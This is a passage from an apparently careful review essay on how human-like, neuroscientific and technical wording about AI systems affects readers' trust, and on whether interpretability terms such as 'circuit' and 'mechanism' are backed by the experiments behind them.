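Participants compared two products, one with a human-like description and the other with a plain one. They were asked which product they would be more likely to trust as a user, which would give its users better output, or both. On the trust question, they chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if we treat the choices as independent, which they were not entirely, since most people made eight. Any average effect on trust was therefore small. On the output question, participants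 also chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time.

The paper's counts for the biological versions alone add up to 601 of 1,243 choices, or 48%, which is within the range of chance. Talk of brains and neurons did not noticeably increase trust in these products.

In two of the eight pairs, one of recommendation apps and one of personal assistants, people chose the product with the human-like description about 56% of the time. These descriptions presented the products as thinking in the first study and as acting independently in the second, so the type of product may matter more than the type of human-like wording.

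Inie and colleagues also report that people preferred the plain description of Judy but the human-like description of its rival. This is probably an artefact of unequal group sizes. In the first study, 177 people saw the plain Judy beside the human-like rival, while only 138 saw the opposite combination, so more people could choose the plain Judy. In the larger group, 50% chose Judy, compared with 43% in the smaller one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

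Gender, education, socio-economic status and self-rated computer knowledge were not significantly related to people's preferences. Age was, but only for personal trust and only barely (p = 0.048). Testing five characteristics against two kinds of trust gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one such result even if none of the characteristics matter. The age group with the clearest preference for human-like descriptions, 61 to 65, had only 26 people, and the 37 people older than that tended to prefer the other kind.

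The plain wording also changed what some people thought they were choosing. One participant preferred a product because it "doesn't use neural networks", though it was the same product with a different name for the networks. Others distrusted both products and chose whichever could do less harm. Their choices may reflect the risks of an investment app or a driverless bus more than the wording.

### A program, an algorithm or an AI

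Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, changed only the name of the system. (This is a different Langer from the one who ran the photocopier experiment.) In their first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, with no further information about the system. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, more complex than "computer" or "automated system", and as having more potential than "algorithm" or "machine learning".

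Although the choice of term changed people's general impression of a system, it made no significant difference when they judged whether the system would be better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read a few sentences about an employee called Chris. In each version, the decision-maker was an "algorithm", a "robot", an "artificial intelligence", one of three other systems, or a human manager. It either assigned Chris maintenance work or evaluated his performance from recorded calls. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted that the decision was good.

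Average trust across the six system names ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 for evaluating Chris and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning him work. The task therefore mattered more than the name. "Sophisticated statistical model" had the highest average trust for evaluations but the lowest for assignments, so a technical-sounding name did not consistently increase trust.

These ranges probably overstate the differences, because each combination of name and task had only about 44 people. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest and lowest of six such averages would typically differ by about 0.6 by chance. The range for assignments is hardly larger than that, while the range for evaluations is about twice as large.

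Participants also had little information about the system besides its name. Langer and colleagues expect the effect would shrink if people knew, for example, that the system had been right in 95% of tests. Interpretability claims usually come with results, which might weaken the effect of vocabulary in the same way. But readers who can't interpret the results may still rely on the words.

### The same articles with different wording

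Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closest to keeping the information constant in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, one of the most recent experiments. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into human-like and plain versions. In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", whereas in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

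Each of 718 people read seven or eight pages in one of these versions. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence supported no effect of wording, and for the other it was inconclusive.

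The evidence about language models alone is thinner. Of the thirteen outcomes, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favoured an effect.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they were less positive about its impact on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some of these opinions. But those articles gave people new reasons to worry, and the survey could still have missed a subtler effect of wording. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI systems have minds or whether any statement about their workings was true.

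### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. The experiment took place in November 2024. The videos lasted under five minutes and had similar introductions, conclusions and graphics. One presented language models as machines that repeatedly predict the next word. Another presented them as tools, with typical uses and advice on writing instructions. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

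The videos differed in content as well as vocabulary, so any difference between their effects can't be attributed to style alone. The machine video also used some mental wording. It explained "attention", the technical name for an operation inside language models, as something that helps a model "pay attention" to clues in the text.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

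The companion video did not raise trust. The companion group gave the lowest average rating for trust in the results from language models (4.31), and the tool group gave the highest (4.77). The machine group and the people who saw no video were in between.

The machine video had no detectable effect on the mental capacities people attributed to language models. But it made people more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15, compared with 4.70 for those who saw no video) and more positive about them (4.98, compared with 4.48). This is consistent with the earlier finding that mechanistic framing lowers people's sense of understanding, because people can feel able to use a system without feeling they understand it. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings of the models' capacities, even though the videos presented very different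 views.

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and found that the companion video had the same effect. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. Some of its answers contained contradictory claims, such as that people could dive at a sunken city and that the authorities had banned diving there.

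Overall, people gave the same answer as the model about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But the machine group followed only 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups. It followed 87% of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may make people more alert to unreliable answers. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so following fewer of them would not necessarily make people more accurate.

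### Trust in a product and belief about its workings

Calling language models companions made people attribute more of a mind to them, but human-like descriptions had almost no average effect on trust in products. These findings are compatible because beliefs about what a system is like inside are only one of many influences on trust. For example, a person can believe that a model has intentions and still doubt its answers. Someone choosing between legal aids may care about bias in the courts without considering whether either product has anything like a neuron.

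Opposite reactions can also cancel out. Suppose a neuroscience-style explanation convinces 20 of 100 readers that a product works like a brain. Ten trust it more because it seems sophisticated, and ten trust it less by the same amount because they don't want a machine with a mind of its own. Average trust stays the same, although a fifth of the readers have changed their beliefs about how the product works.

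The null result from Inie and colleagues is therefore good evidence that biological wording has little average effect on trust in products like those in their study. It is much weaker evidence about interpretability claims, because nobody asked participants whether they believed Judy had "digital neurons" or what these did.

Neuroscience style in interpretability claims can suggest that a model has feelings or that researchers measured its internal activity, and an experiment would need to separate the two. After reading that a model's "neurons fire when it senses praise", people could rate how likely it is that the model feels something, that researchers recorded the activity of individual units, and that removing the direction lowers the model's accuracy. One reader might dismiss the whole claim because "senses" sounds like hype, while another might believe it because "neurons fire" sounds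 like a laboratory measurement. Averaging a single belief rating across both readers could hide both effects.

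## What experts do with technical explanations

An interpretability researcher who reads that a model's "neurons fire when it senses praise" can ask which units, if any, were recorded. Most participants in the experiments on wording knew too little about neural networks to ask that. It is hard to say whether technical wording affects experts less, partly because there are several kinds of expert.

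Suppose three people read the invented film-review claim. A linguist, who has subject expertise, knows how people express praise and blame, and might think of something else the direction could represent. A machine-learning engineer has general AI expertise and knows what it means to remove a direction from a network's activity. Someone who has run many such experiments has method expertise and knows why the result for the random direction is less reassuring than it looks.

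In the 2008 study by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, the experts who were not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience knew about the brain. They probably also knew more than the novices about the psychology that the neuroscience was supposed to explain, so either kind of knowledge could have helped them discount it.

### Training in mathematics

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) comes closer to separating the two. Eriksson asked 200 American online workers with postgraduate degrees (88% master's, 12% PhD) to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation for a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects." The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither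 abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The advantage depended on the field of their degree:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
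| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities or social science, even though they were presumably the closest to being experts on foragers and former prisoners. It didn't impress the people most likely to understand equations, which suggests that knowing about the added material protects readers better than knowing about the subject. Experience of reading research didn't help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

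The evidence for this is fairly weak. Eriksson didn't ask whether anyone specialised in anthropology or the sociology of prisons, and he points out that people with science degrees may differ from the others in something besides mathematical training. The figure of −1.3 also has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the equation could have raised scientists' ratings slightly.

Like the irrelevant neuroscience, the equation was added to the text and didn't change the existing wording. Readers who assumed the equation meant something had some reason to think better of the research, because the researchers seemed to have built a model as well as collected data. Participants also rated the quality of the research, not how much they believed its findings.

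If Eriksson's pattern holds for interpretability claims, the two technical styles could affect machine-learning researchers differently. These researchers can usually tell whether an equation makes sense, but many have no training in brain science. When a claim refers to a "region" or a "lesion", they may be in the same position as a sociologist reading an equation.

### Experience with machine learning

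Data scientists build and check models for a living, so they might be hard to impress with a technical display. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models. One tool builds a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so users can see each one on its own chart. The other, SHAP, explains a more complicated model with Shapley values, like those in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues. The models used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and neither tool showed the inside of a neural network.

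The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met at work. They then planted examples of these problems in the census data and watched 11 other data scientists at a large technology company explore it with one of the tools. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model predict unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

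On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the tools' real output. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs with the least influence on the predictions appeared to have the most. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't responding only to the presence of a chart. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, and thought the model about as ready for use. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Overall,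 about two-thirds of participants leaned towards putting the model into use.

Few participants could say what the charts showed, although all had access to a tutorial. Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the contribution of an input to a prediction. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described this axis accurately and 16.4% described it partly accurately. Another 23.4% repeated its label, and 54.6% got it wrong, often by mistaking the score for the prediction itself. For the other two kinds of chart, 1.9% described the axis accurately.

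Their confidence had some basis, however, since people who felt they understood better tended to score higher on four multiple-choice questions about reading the charts (a correlation of 0.49). The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show that the charts raised anyone's trust. These data scientists missed problems and approved a flawed model, which is the evidence that they trusted the tools too much, but some of them might have done the same without any tool.

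More experience seems to have helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but these relationships were weak (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports a clearer advantage for experts. Participants reviewed loan applications with help from two models, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%. According to Sunny, AI experts had "calibrated trust" in both models, while novices responded most to whether they saw an explanation. But this is weak evidence, because the study had only 15 participants, about one for each combination of four kinds of explanation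 and three levels of familiarity with AI, and Sunny gives no trust ratings for experts or novices.

### Trust in numbers without labels

General AI expertise may also give people new reasons to trust something they don't understand. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 53 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in chatty English, one just stated its next move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

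The numbers were Q-values, a learning algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. All three robots chose the move with the highest value, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or explain what the numbers meant. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed. The table shows which of the two less talkative robots each group ranked higher.

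| | AI students | People without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear preference |
| Understandability | Stated moves | Stated moves |
| Confidence in the robot | No clear preference | Stated moves |
| Deserving a second chance | No clear preference | Stated moves |
| Friendliness | Stated moves | Stated moves |

The AI students thought the robot with the numbers was harder to understand but more intelligent. Their written comments suggest two reasons. Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, and some said that the "under-the-hood math" made it more trustworthy. Many also expected to use the numbers to predict the robot's behaviour or fix its mistakes, if they could work out what the numbers meant. Some credited their AI course with making this possible.

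Some of the people without AI knowledge, by contrast, didn't expect ever to understand the numbers and took this as evidence of a higher intelligence. One wrote of NR, the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision.

Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' faith in numbers unwarranted. This seems right for judgments of intelligence, because all three robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves. But the students who inferred that the numbers came from an algorithm were correct, and a few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. The numbers were also the most faithful explanation, since the robot used them to choose its moves. The conversational reasons came from a separate system that produced plausible accounts of what a person might have been thinking. The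 AI students ranked the robot with these reasons first on all five qualities.

Rankings can also make faith in numbers look stronger than it is, because a robot can rise in a ranking when people think less of another. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers on intelligence, but the AI students ranked the stated moves, such as "I will move right", significantly lower. Several of them dismissed these statements as something a simple line of code could print. The AI students' preference for numbers may therefore have partly reflected a well-founded low opinion of the stated moves. The groups probably also differed in age and other ways besides knowledge of AI.

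Despite these problems, the comments show how some knowledge of a field can encourage trust. A student who has learned that AI systems run on numbers may see a display of numbers as the real explanation and assume a more advanced student could read it. Likewise, a machine-learning researcher might treat "the sentiment circuit" as the kind of placeholder Cruz and Lombrozo described, and trust that interpretability specialists know what it consists of.

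### Technical wording in peer review

Machine-learning researchers who peer-review a conference paper can read all of it, and their scores help decide whether the conference accepts it. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) analysed 124,615 reviews of 32,638 papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zheng measured how much of each abstract consisted of long words, counting specialist terms separately from general vocabulary.

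Papers with more of either kind of word used to get slightly higher scores. The table shows the difference in score, in standard deviations, between a paper at the median and one that had more long words than 90% of submissions.

| | Human reviewers, 2018–2020 | Human reviewers, 2023–2025 | Language model, 2018–2020 | Language model, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist terms | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
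| Other long words | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.094 |

The last two columns come from 81,850 reviews that one family of language models wrote in early 2025, using the same prompt for papers from every year, so the standards applied could not have changed between the 2018 and 2025 papers. Zheng therefore attributes the fall in the human columns to reviewers no longer rewarding elaborate prose once chatbots could produce it for anyone. Sensible readers should respond this way when technical wording becomes a weaker sign of quality, as in the earlier example of sound and unsound claims.

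But the figures have another possible explanation. The better papers may have happened to contain more long words in 2018, and chatbots may have spread long words evenly across good and bad papers by 2025. Reviewers who cared only about the research would then have produced the same decline. The language model's scores could have stayed the same if it simply gave higher scores to papers with long words. Zheng checked that 40 lists of random words didn't produce a similar decline, but random words were probably never a sign of quality, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

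The decline was also uneven. The advantage of specialist terms had almost disappeared by 2020, returned over the next three years and disappeared again in 2024. The advantage was small even at its largest, and it concerned abstracts on all machine learning topics, not just interpretability.

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* that reviewers for the same conference in 2025 gave higher contribution scores to papers with more equations and tables. Unlike Eriksson's equation, these were presumably relevant to the research, and a paper with more of them may contain more work, so the result is weak evidence that mathematics impresses reviewers more than it should.

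The two analyses produced conflicting results on readability. Jung and colleagues found that accepted papers tended to be slightly easier to read than rejected ones before ChatGPT, and harder afterwards. Zheng made the same comparison using abstracts and found that those of accepted papers tended to be harder to read before ChatGPT, with no relationship afterwards. Abstracts may differ from full papers in this respect, but the conflict is a reason not to read much into either result.

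### Familiarity with the method

None of these studies tested interpretability researchers on claims about the inside of a network. The nearest evidence on method expertise concerns tools for explaining simpler models. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. After the researchers accounted for this experience, familiarity with interpretability and with the tool itself made no significant difference. But people rated their own familiarity, and those ratings probably overlapped with general experience, which makes a separate effect hard to detect. Truss and colleagues found smaller gains among frequent users of such tools but didn't test their understanding, so that result doesn't show whether method expertise matters.

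Interpretability researchers know much more about their methods than most of these participants knew about SHAP. But the data scientists' mistakes suggest that this knowledge helps only if people stop to use it. Many of the data scientists accepted a chart that should have made them suspicious, even though they had a tutorial available.

Familiarity with technical vocabulary could weaken or strengthen its effect on experts' trust. A researcher may read "circuit" as a routine label for some parts that matter to a task, and so believe the claim no more than she would in plain words. Or she may assume that the writer had traced the connections, because the authors she trusts usually do so before using the word. An experiment could test this by showing researchers the mechanistic version of the film-review claim, taking it away, and asking whether anyone had traced how the parts were connected.

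## When the vocabulary of interpretability goes beyond its evidence

Whether a claim's vocabulary is justified depends on the experiments behind it. The word "circuit", for example, is justified only if the researchers who used it traced the connections between the parts, which can be checked without studying what readers assume the word means.

Critics within AI have raised this problem for fifty years. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave their routines names like UNDERSTAND before they had any evidence that the routines understood anything. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He suggested that programmers instead name such a routine G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it implemented part of understanding.

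Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Their examples of suggestive names include "thought vector", for a list of numbers that a network computes. They also criticised mathematics that impresses readers without making the argument clearer, much like the stray equation in Eriksson's experiment. Suggestive names are hard to get rid of because, once a name has a technical meaning, later authors must either repeat it or confuse readers by replacing it.

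### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The field's own name is ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word.

| "Mechanistic" research is | What the label tells a reader about the evidence |
|---|---|
| Research that finds the causes, inside a network, that lead from input to output | The researchers should have intervened on the network |
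| Any research that describes a network's internals | They looked inside, but may have found only correlations |
| Research by members of a particular community, many of whom came from AI safety | Nothing, since it describes the authors |
| Any interpretability research | Almost nothing |

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which were attracting a lot of criticism. Some researchers now want a definition even narrower than the first one in the table, under which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. For example, when a model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B", part of the explanation is a set of attention heads that locate an earlier "A" and what came after it. The narrower definition also requires an explanation of how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output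 into a prediction.

Most researchers use "mechanistic" more loosely. A popular guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out a well-known paper that used it. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the label helps attract students and funding, so researchers who had been doing similar work for years have adopted it. A reader who takes "mechanistic" to mean "tested by intervention" will therefore sometimes be wrong.

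*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* finds the same ambiguity in "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit", and sorts claims by the evidence they need. If the activity in one layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activity also changes how often the chatbot refuses, they can say that the activity affects refusals on the prompts they tested. They can't call it *the* refusal mechanism, or assume it will work the same way when someone finds a new way to get around refusals.

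### Many explanations for one small network

Saying "the mechanism" instead of "a mechanism" can make a claim much stronger. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit and search very widely for interpretations.

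They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logical operations, such as AND and OR, to its neurons in a way that fitted the neurons' activity. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

In their second method, the researchers started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tried one algorithm that computed "A or B, but not both" and another that computed "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a group of neurons carried out a step of the algorithm, they replaced its activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

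Under the paper's definition, two explanations are incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of these 45,702 explanations are incompatible in this sense, but many of the circuits may differ only in a spare connection, and most people would consider those variations on one explanation. The two algorithms, however, are different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and the standard test couldn't distinguish between them.

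The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

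All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why. The problem has also appeared at least once in published research, though again on a simple task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network did the same thing. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

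It is reasonable to reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may not care which of several circuits she works with, as long as her changes have the expected effect. But her evidence shows only that the circuit she found is sufficient for the task, not that the network has no others.

### Findings in untrained networks

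In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. If researchers test 10,000 places at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will appear significant by chance.

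Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025). They took the language model BERT, replaced everything it had learned with random numbers, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted this better than chance.

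The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random network does receive the words of the review, whereas a dead fish receives no information from a photograph. "Dreadful" and "delightful" produce different activity in the network, and a classifier can learn to use the difference. The classifier may therefore have found real information about the reviews, but this does not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment, because a random network has learned nothing.

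A larger study suggests that automated checks can miss this mistake. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features, to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also applied them to copies of the same models with random parameters instead of trained ones.

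To measure how interpretable the features were, the researchers sampled 100 from each autoencoder and used a language model to describe what activated each one. They then gave the model texts with some words marked and had it use the description to classify whether those words had activated the feature. Features scored high if the model did this accurately.

In many cases, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. The scores did carry some information, because they fell to roughly chance level in a control where each occurrence of a word produced a new random input.

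However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one word or a few words, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. A feature that responds only to "dreadful" is easy to describe correctly, so it can score well even in a network that has learned nothing. The score therefore supports the description ("responds to the word 'dreadful'") but not the claim that the network has learned a concept of bad films.

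Both teams recommend running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. This tests whether the finding depends on what the network learned, whereas removing a random direction, as in the film-review example, tests whether the sentiment direction matters more than others in the same network. When Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues applied their version of the randomised-network test to classifiers trained on a network's activity, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call the test a very low bar, because a finding can depend on training and still be described incorrectly.

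### Causal words and unstated assumptions

"Drives", "mediates" and "controls" all mean that one thing causes another. An experiment can support such a claim only under conditions where its result rules out all causes but one. Economists and statisticians call these conditions identification assumptions.

In the film-review example, the claim that the model normally uses the direction to judge sentiment assumes that removing the direction disturbed nothing else the task needs and didn't push the network into an unusual state. The measured fall in accuracy would be the same whether or not these assumptions were true.

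Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether published papers state their assumptions. They chose ten papers that covered four kinds of method and included several of the best known in the field. One person read and coded each paper.

| | Papers (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Had a section on identification assumptions | 0 |
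| Discussed such assumptions in part | 6 |
| Did not state any | 4 |
| Tested whether a key assumption was false | 0 |
| Partly examined what would follow if one were false | 3 |
| Treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim, without stating the assumptions | 5 |
| Did so in part | 3 |

Only two papers clearly separated what they measured from what they had to assume. Both were mainly about how such measurements can mislead. One, by Makelov and colleagues, showed that swapping in activity along what seemed to be the right direction could change a model's behaviour as expected, even though that behaviour might not normally depend on the direction.

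Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a measure of success for a statement of assumptions. This was least common among papers on activation patching (2 of 7 under the stricter rule), perhaps because critics have written a lot about how that method can go wrong.

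The second result, none in 30, adds almost nothing to the finding of none in ten, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and nobody can tell from an abstract whether the paper has a particular section. Lin and Liu used abstracts because they are what a hurried reader will see, but abstracts in any field have little room for assumptions.

The coders also disagreed a lot. They gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was somewhat higher for substitution, at 0.43. Lin and Liu suggest that the low agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easier to recognise. But unclear coding rules could also have caused the low agreement.

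Even the full-text result covers only ten papers, which the researchers picked themselves, so it can't show how common the problem is, as they acknowledge. Interpretability researchers also had no particular reason to follow the economics convention of giving assumptions their own section, and six of the ten papers did discuss some assumptions. The audit is reasonable evidence that readers of even prominent papers have to work out for themselves which assumptions a causal word depends on, though it doesn't show that any of the claims are false.

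### Does a technical term earn its place?

Plain language wouldn't solve this problem, because plain words can be even less precise. "The model knows that the review is positive" contains no jargon, but it's hard to say what experiment would prove it wrong.

A technical term can be better if it has a definition that researchers can test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, and to describe step by step how real parts of the network produce its behaviour. They also adopt three conditions for saying that some activity represents a property, such as positive sentiment:

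- It contains information about the property, so a classifier can detect the property from it.
- The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at the task.
- It can misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the activity from a positive review into the processing of a negative one, the model should become more likely to call the negative review positive.

The researchers in the film-review example have evidence for the second condition, although the removal might have affected something besides sentiment. They haven't tested the third, so "represents" would be premature, but they can use its definition to choose their next experiment. *Causality is Key* makes a similar case for causal vocabulary, arguing that using it requires researchers to specify what they changed and which other explanations remain.

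This defence works only for terms that people use as defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that researchers have used several of the field's definitions inconsistently, which makes methods hard to compare. They also suggest how to tell whether a term is worth having. A precise explanation rules out many possible results, and a fruitful one gives a high probability to results that researchers didn't have when they proposed it.

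We can therefore test a term by asking whether it leads to a prediction that the plain description doesn't, and whether anyone has checked that prediction. If either answer is no, the writer could replace the term with McDermott's G0034 without losing anything the evidence supports.

Suppose someone claims that the sentiment direction "drives a circuit" through a particular attention head. Using invented figures, say that cutting the connection to that head has a 90% chance of lowering accuracy if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, since cutting connections often does some damage. If accuracy falls, the odds that the claim is true go up by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). If it doesn't, they go down by a factor of 5 (0.5 / 0.1). The word "circuit" is justified here because it exposed the claim to a result that could have counted strongly against it. If both chances had been 50%,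 neither result would have changed the odds.

Researchers have already made some checks of this kind.

| Claim | Further prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude works out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the capital | Swapping Texas for California should change "Austin" to "Sacramento" | It did |
| A GPT model keeps facts in certain layers | Changing those layers should be an effective way to edit a fact | Finding where a fact seemed to be did not ensure that editing there worked |
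| The features an autoencoder finds are the model's own basic units | Autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features | About a third of a larger one's features were absent from a smaller one |
| This is the circuit that computes XOR | No other circuit in the network should compute it perfectly | 84 others did |

The second result comes from *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), which discusses it as an example of an incomplete mechanism. The paper argues that many studies find a part that affects behaviour and call this a mechanistic explanation without saying what the part does. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with speech. They had long known which circuits were involved, but understood them better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires. Vilas and colleagues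 warn that incomplete mechanisms can give a false sense of understanding, though they don't measure this.

A term that fails a check doesn't always have to be dropped. The autoencoder result from Leask and colleagues, reported by Lin and Liu, is evidence against calling features the model's basic units, but not against using "feature" for a direction that tracks something recognisable. Similarly, the XOR result rules out "the circuit", which implies there is only one, but still allows "a circuit".

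Some neuroscience terms can lose their testable meaning when applied to language models. Calling part of a brain a region implies that neighbouring cells do related work, so damage to one spot should affect some abilities more than others. But the order of units within a language model's layer is arbitrary, and shuffling them wouldn't change the model's answers if the connections were shuffled to match. "Sentiment region" therefore makes no testable prediction about neighbouring units unless it refers to something like a range of layers. Other borrowed terms, such as the "workspace" in Claude, imply several predictions, and each needs its own test.

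### Disclosure rules and checklists

Lin and Liu propose that authors who use causal language follow five rules. They should state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the method that is supposed to establish the cause, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They should also test each main assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they should explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false.

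For the film-review claim, a short version might look like this:

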